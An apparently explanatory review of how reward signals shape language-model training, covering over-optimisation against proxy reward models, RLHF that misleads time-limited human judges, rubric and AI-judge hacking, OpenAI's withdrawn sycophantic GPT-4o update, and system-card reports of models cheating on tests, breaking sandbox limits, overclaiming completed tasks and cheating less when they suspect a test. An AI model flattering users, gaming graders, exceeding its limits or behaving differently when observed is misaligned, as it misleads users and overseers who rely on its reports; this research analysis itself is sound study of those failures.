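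Wen and colleagues used the method to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On a separate reward model from Anthropic's production system, this assistant scored about as highly on average as an assistant trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where correctness can be checked most directly.

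### New knowledge or more reliable use of old knowledge?

A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts already has some ability to solve it, so training that raises its success rate to nine in ten makes that ability far more useful without adding much knowledge. To distinguish added knowledge from greater reliability, researchers measure how many problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) allowed 16 attempts per problem. They trained models on the AIME 2024 problems without answers and also tested them on AIME 2025. Scores are percentages.

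| Model and reward | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, sixteen | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, untrained | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| Voting | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| Voting plus variety | 20.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 12.0 | 39.4 | 8.2 | 30.8 |
| Voting | 20.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 | 25.4 |
| Voting plus variety | 25.4 | 38.1 | 16.5 | 34.7 |

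After training by voting, the smaller model solved five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (16.7 per cent) whether it had one attempt or sixteen. It apparently solved the same five every time and never solved the rest. It had become more reliable on those five but had lost right answers it used to find occasionally. Three other label-free methods also tended to improve single attempts while making answers less varied. But this narrowing isn't inevitable. Training the larger model by voting on MATH-500 raised its sixteen-attempt score on AIME 2025 from 30.8 to 34.3.

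He and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model on each of 25 problems, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured, right or wrong. In two others the answer changed from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. But training on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers corrected the model's answers to two problems it hadn't trained on. Direct training had corrected the same two, so the model was probably already close to solving them.

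In an appendix, He and colleagues nevertheless argue that voting lets a model solve a broader range of problems. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8 per cent when they took the most common of its 1,024 answers, and the trained model scored 68.1 per cent with single answers. (They attribute these scores to AIME 2024, but the trained model's score is the one that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.) This shows that a trained model can do better than the votes it started from, presumably because practice on some problems improves the votes on others. It does not show that the model gained new knowledge, because a vote can miss a right answer that the model already finds often. The model that answers 398 in 45 per cent of its attempts and the correct 408 in 40 per cent would get the problem wrong in any large vote.

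Zhou and colleagues prevented much of the narrowing by giving extra reward to unusual lines of reasoning among responses with the same voting status and making other changes to keep the model's outputs varied. On AIME 2025, the smaller model solved 42.0 per cent of problems within sixteen attempts, up from 30.0 before training. Even this gain may not be new knowledge, because training could have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15 per cent chance of solving it within sixteen, and raising its success rate to one in ten lifts that chance to 81 per cent.

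## Experiments that optimise against a learned reward model

Unlike a self-generated reward, a reward model can bring in outside knowledge, because developers train it on people's judgements. But it copies those judgements imperfectly, and training against it can lead to over-optimisation, in which its score keeps rising while true quality falls. To detect when the score and true quality diverge, researchers have to know the true quality of many responses at every stage of training, which is expensive if people have to judge them.

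### A reward model in the human's place

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

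They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. With the starting policy's average set to zero, the gold score R followed these curves:

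- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples, with a gold score of 1.25. Drawing 60,000 samples, about 40 times as many, lowers the score only to 1.16, a loss of less than a tenth of the gain. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy, because each update builds on the last.

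With larger proxies, the reinforcement-learning curve peaked later and higher, because β was lower while α was nearly the same as with small proxies. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd. For example, if α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results, but going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not.

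In one example, Gao and colleagues used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score among ten samples was "A sponge", which is correct. Among 100 samples it was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Among 30,000 it was a remark about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold score is therefore not a correctness signal either. The experiment measures how far optimisation can make the two models' scores diverge, but it does not measure the gold model's errors.

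Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to features that stop tracking quality once the policy has moved far enough. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy could not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that the proxy puts 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score, so half of the apparent gain is noise but the gold score does not fall.

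### More comparisons and newer methods

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it on newer models. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The data limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. The best of m random draws from a bell curve improves only as √(2 log m), so each further comparison adds less. The other limit arises because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses, even when the data identify them. K should therefore grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors.

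A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 improved the best gold score, and if the formula holds beyond the tested range, improving it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

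The pattern also held when random noise changed 33.6 per cent of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. But Aouad and colleagues chose the number of samples that gave the highest gold score, which a developer without a gold model can't do. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training a new one.

Over-optimisation also affects DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, and found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods. Correcting for response length did not stop the decline in response quality and may have made it worse. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO's training loss can keep falling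 while the model's responses become worse than before training.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark of responses with known rankings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The reward model must pick the one acceptable response out of four for most prompts, so guessing scores 25 per cent on these. The best reward model averaged 84.1 per cent.

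The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from a set of other tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and performance was 0.87. The benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a policy that began with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to roughly the same level, around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often brought no improvement, because they were built from a different base model than the policy.

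One reason for such mismatches, according to Razin and colleagues, is that a benchmark tests the reward model on other models' responses, whereas training uses responses from the current policy. *RewardBench 2* also reports each run's best intermediate version, which hides any later fall in performance. Its results are therefore better evidence of how much a policy can learn from a reward model than of how long a developer can safely train on it.

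Later tests also found weak correlations, but their evidence is limited. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out reasons before choosing a response. On one benchmark, the models' accuracy correlated only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained with them, while a score that also accounted for their reasons correlated 0.95. But the models' accuracies were all between 73 and 76 per cent, and such a narrow range makes a low correlation likely even if accuracy matters.

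*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations for its benchmark of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, compared with 0.14 or less for two older benchmarks of personal preferences. All the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers had ranked only six reward models. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.8 could plausibly arise by chance.

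### Judges with a time limit

A gold reward model can show that a policy has exploited a proxy, but not whether the policy would also fool people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it would, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

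For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model built from judgements of such arguments, and another on a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. No large set of human judgements existed for the programs, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

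The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct verdicts. The table compares their judgements before and after reinforcement learning. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both times.

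| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Judges' errors | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. With the specialised reward model, the judges did worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes each time and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the judges hadn't become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote more tangled programs, some of which passed every test the judges thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

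### A re-test with the missing text restored

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious faults in this set-up in a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The software also cut the policy's copy of the passage to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

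Chandna and colleagues then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore accounts for most of the gain, but the original decline must have disappeared because of the newer model or the reasoning. In their summary, they nevertheless attribute the original problem entirely to the missing passage.

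In the version of the post published as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers reply that they withheld the passage because real judges lack time to check long articles, and that cutting text is common in training software. The first point may justify giving a reward model limited information, though this one had less than the hired readers, who could see the passage. It does not justify hiding the passage from the policy, which could not learn to answer correctly without it.

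The re-test covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the software also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun that experiment without these limits. The human judgements remain good evidence that a policy can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its reward contains little information about correctness, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens in ordinary preference training.

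### Rubrics and AI judges

For questions with no single right answer, many developers now write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the met criteria's share of the total weight. If three criteria for a medical answer have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge marks the first and last as met, the reward is 0.7.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both judges against a panel of three leading models. On individual criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 83 per cent of the time in medicine and 76 per cent in science, while the stronger judge agreed 92 per cent of the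 time in both fields. The panel members agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, scoring 79 to 81 per cent on macro-F1, an accuracy score.

Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39 per cent of the weak judge's new credits at first and 65 per cent by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge improved until training ended.

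The weak judge made about seven times as many false awards as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that the answers only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one.

Using a stronger judge did not fix faults in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with that judge to the original. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

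The rubrics may explain why, since 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 9 per cent for being accurate or leaving something out. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the verdicts without a rubric also came from AI judges. Doctors might value completeness more than those judges did, or object more to the false claims.

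### Planting a known bias

Real AI judges have many biases, so researchers can rarely tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one bias at a time to an ordinary AI judge. A response earned a bonus of 0.5 whenever it showed a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-4B after training on two kinds of task. A dash marks the two settings in which the model never learned to exploit the bias.

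| Reward | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary AI judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | – | 43.2 |

On health questions, the models rewarded for particular words or blessings still scored slightly higher than they did at the start. Training with a biased judge can therefore improve a policy even when the policy exploits the judge, though these models improved less than those trained with the ordinary judge.

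The policy began to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On instructions, it began to exploit the bonus for particular words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that the timing depends on whether a feature is already associated with good responses. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good responses than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common in good responses. Ordinary learning would therefore have made the favoured words more frequent even without the bonus. This explanation fits all six cases of exploitation, but six cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

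Another AI judge may not detect the damage. The model that learned self-praise while training on instructions was far worse at following them than the one trained with the ordinary judge, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favoured the same habits that the biased reward had taught.

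### Remedies

Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not change the gold score at any given distance from that policy, so it acted only as a form of early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Collecting fresh labels during training should help more, because the new reward model learns from the responses that the policy now produces. If developers divide a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' curve implies that the gold score rises by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round yields a gold score of 3.1 and three rounds yield 6.4. This calculation assumes that every round is as productive as the first.

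*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

Several reward models together should be harder to exploit than one if they make different mistakes. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier experiments found that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four language models from different developers. The reward became smoother, but the policy still learned patterns of reasoning that most of the four approved even though the solutions were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges made similar mistakes, so these four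 models may also have shared errors, which averaging does not remove.

Rubrics can also change during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a one-line change to the reward that varies the rubric without extra calls to the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that revising rubrics during training addresses only faults that the policy has already shown, so it simulates how a policy might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training starts.

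Developers can also check a sample of answers against the truth, as Shafayat and colleagues did to find where training by majority vote peaked. Checking 400 answers measures accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, enough to reveal a large fall but not a small one. That is far fewer than the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed before they learned much. Where some answers are checkable, detecting that a reward has begun to fail can therefore take much less correctness information than training on correctness would.

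Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. The probabilities with and without the rubric converge as the policy learns the rubric. With the weak judge, the probabilities stopped converging within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. With the strong judge, they converged until training stopped, although the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model. The method can detect when a policy has stopped learning the rubric's criteria, but it can't detect whether those criteria are wrong.

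## What deployed systems show

Companies use many rewards at once to train the models they release, and they seldom publish what each reward contributed. Their reports are therefore better evidence of what a model did than of why. But these models are far more capable than most in the experiments, and people use them for a very wide range of tasks, which exposes faults that a small experiment would miss.

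### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, its chatbot, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fault was obvious by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

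OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. ChatGPT's training combines several rewards, such as rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe or popular with users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

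Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply scores 1 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.1*w*. The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.6. If *w* starts at 0.5, three changes that each add 0.05 would pass when tested separately, but together they would raise *w* to 0.65.

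OpenAI's offline tests included mathematics, coding and general chat, but none measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward came from the same kind of ratings, so success in the trial partly confirmed that training had raised the ratings it was meant to raise, much as a proxy's score keeps rising during over-optimisation. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response.

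Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems such as deception block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to recruit volunteers for earlier testing. It did not say it would stop training on users' ratings.

The sycophancy appeared with the update, which is strong evidence that something in the update caused it. There is much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Retraining the model without that one reward would have tested the explanation, but neither account describes such a run.

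### Models that cheat on tests

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The small models that Zhang trained on weak programming tests did not learn to exploit those tests, but some deployed models do cheat on tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but it had no obvious reason to let METR exaggerate such an unflattering result. According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card, its published account of the model's testing, also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results.

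METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The Decoder article *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

Anthropic measures cheating with tasks that have no honest solution, so any pass must be a false positive. The table shows how often each model cheated, in per cent, with and without an instruction not to. The figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a web page about the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and from All Things How's account of the system card for Opus 4.7.

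| Model | Coding, no instruction | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use, no instruction | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0 | 12.5 | – | – |

The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which is consistent with 40 attempts each. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between 45 and 37.5 per cent, but not Opus 4.7's fall from 45 to 12.5. That model evidently could hold back, but often did so only when told to.

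Later models stayed within their limits more often on a larger test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by going outside the limits set for it. Mythos 5 went outside its limits in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

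It is hard to know how much of this improvement carries over to ordinary use, because the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the version on general release, also mentioned a suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one task identifying it as part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. Across a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30, but on tests that were harder to recognise as tests, the two seemed to overclaim and exploit weak marking about equally often. These results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

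Cheating in tests designed to tempt a model is also weak evidence of how often it cheats elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety or permission controls in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses Anthropic monitored internally, and that it was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task.

None of these rates shows that the models learned to cheat from faulty rewards. Egashira and colleagues' experiments make that explanation plausible, because they planted a fault and watched models learn to exploit it. But a deployed model might also have learned to cheat from text written by people, or from rewards that made finishing a task matter more than following its rules. The falling rates are just as hard to explain, since developers change many parts of training between releases.

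### Right/wrong marking and guessing

A verifier that never makes a mistake can still reward guessing over admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" however small *p* is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

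If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. Kalai and colleagues propose setting *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence a model should have before answering. A guess then beats "I don't know" only when *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 for a threshold of 90 per cent. For 75 per cent it should be 3, although the paper gives it as 2. They would state the threshold in the question, so that a model could adapt to different thresholds.

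The same marks have a similar effect when used as rewards in GRPO. Suppose a model responds to a question 16 times, and one response is right by luck, ten are wrong and five are "I don't know".

| Marking | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| One point off for an error | +2.56 | −0.72 | +0.92 |

Unless false answers are penalized, the update discourages them and honest admissions of ignorance equally. Adding a penalty makes it encourage those admissions. Either way, it encourages lucky guesses most strongly, which helps if the model is asked the same question again but may teach it to guess on others.

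Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who compete on such benchmarks produce models that bluff. This part of their case rests on a calculation and a survey, not a training experiment, and benchmark marks aren't necessarily the rewards used in training. Marking also didn't create the problem, because the paper shows that a model trained only to predict text, even error-free text, should make false statements about arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Marking without a penalty for wrong answers would explain why later training fails to remove such errors.

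Published scores show how much the marking scheme matters. OpenAI reported these results in 2025 for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column gives the score after subtracting a point for each error.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | +3 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | −2 |
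| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | +31 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | +26 |

The newer model, o3, is more accurate in both tests but scores lower in both when errors are penalized. It made more claims, both true and false. Rewarding guesses would produce this pattern, but OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

Some developers now count errors when they report results. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives a *net accuracy* score for factual questions. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers than Mythos 5 but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. This is a change in how Anthropic evaluates its models and doesn't show that it now penalises errors in training.

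### Progress with and without exact checking

If correctness signals matter, models should improve fastest where developers can check answers exactly. Mathematics fits this prediction well. In the language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, so a false proof almost never passes. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *AI #196*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same post describes AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing, where no program can check whether a shorter version is as good.

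Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest results, which follow its earlier finding that time horizons doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. Models have also improved at designing new tests for AI systems, a task that is hard to score. METR rated their work "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", but its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

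These results don't establish which kind of ability is growing faster, because hours of software work and a verdict such as "borderline" aren't measured on a common scale. Tasks that are hard to score during training are also hard to score when measuring progress. A lenient judge would make progress look faster than it is, and a judge who became stricter as models improved, as Chatbot Arena's voters did, would hide some of the progress.

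OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work fit the prediction less closely. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 for analysis and 43 for building research infrastructure. If success depended only on how easily the work can be checked, agents should have done better at writing code than at communication. But the coding tasks may simply have been harder, and a passable message is easier to accept as finished than a program that has to run.

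Differences in difficulty also confound other comparisons. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 77 per cent on olympiad-style science questions and 25 per cent on open-ended research tasks. The research tasks are harder to do as well as harder to mark, so the gap can't be attributed to marking alone.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up since developers introduced reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. It measured progress mainly in programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can score them, and so overstate what AI can do in messier work, which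 partly explains the gap between benchmark progress and everyday usefulness.

An exact checker also helps after training. A model that finds a valid proof in only 2 per cent of its attempts has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one in 200 attempts, and the proof checker Lean will identify it. A model that writes one excellent essay in 50 gains much less from 200 attempts, because somebody has to recognise the good ones. AI systems could therefore advance faster in mathematics than in writing, even if developers had trained both abilities equally well.

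When no program can check the answer, developers can use AI judges, but these make their own errors. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it resembles what Mahmoud and colleagues found when they trained a model on rubrics.

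Companies could distinguish between these explanations by training copies of a model with different rewards, but outsiders rarely know even what data a released model learned from. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Even evaluators with privileged access cannot always publish what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.
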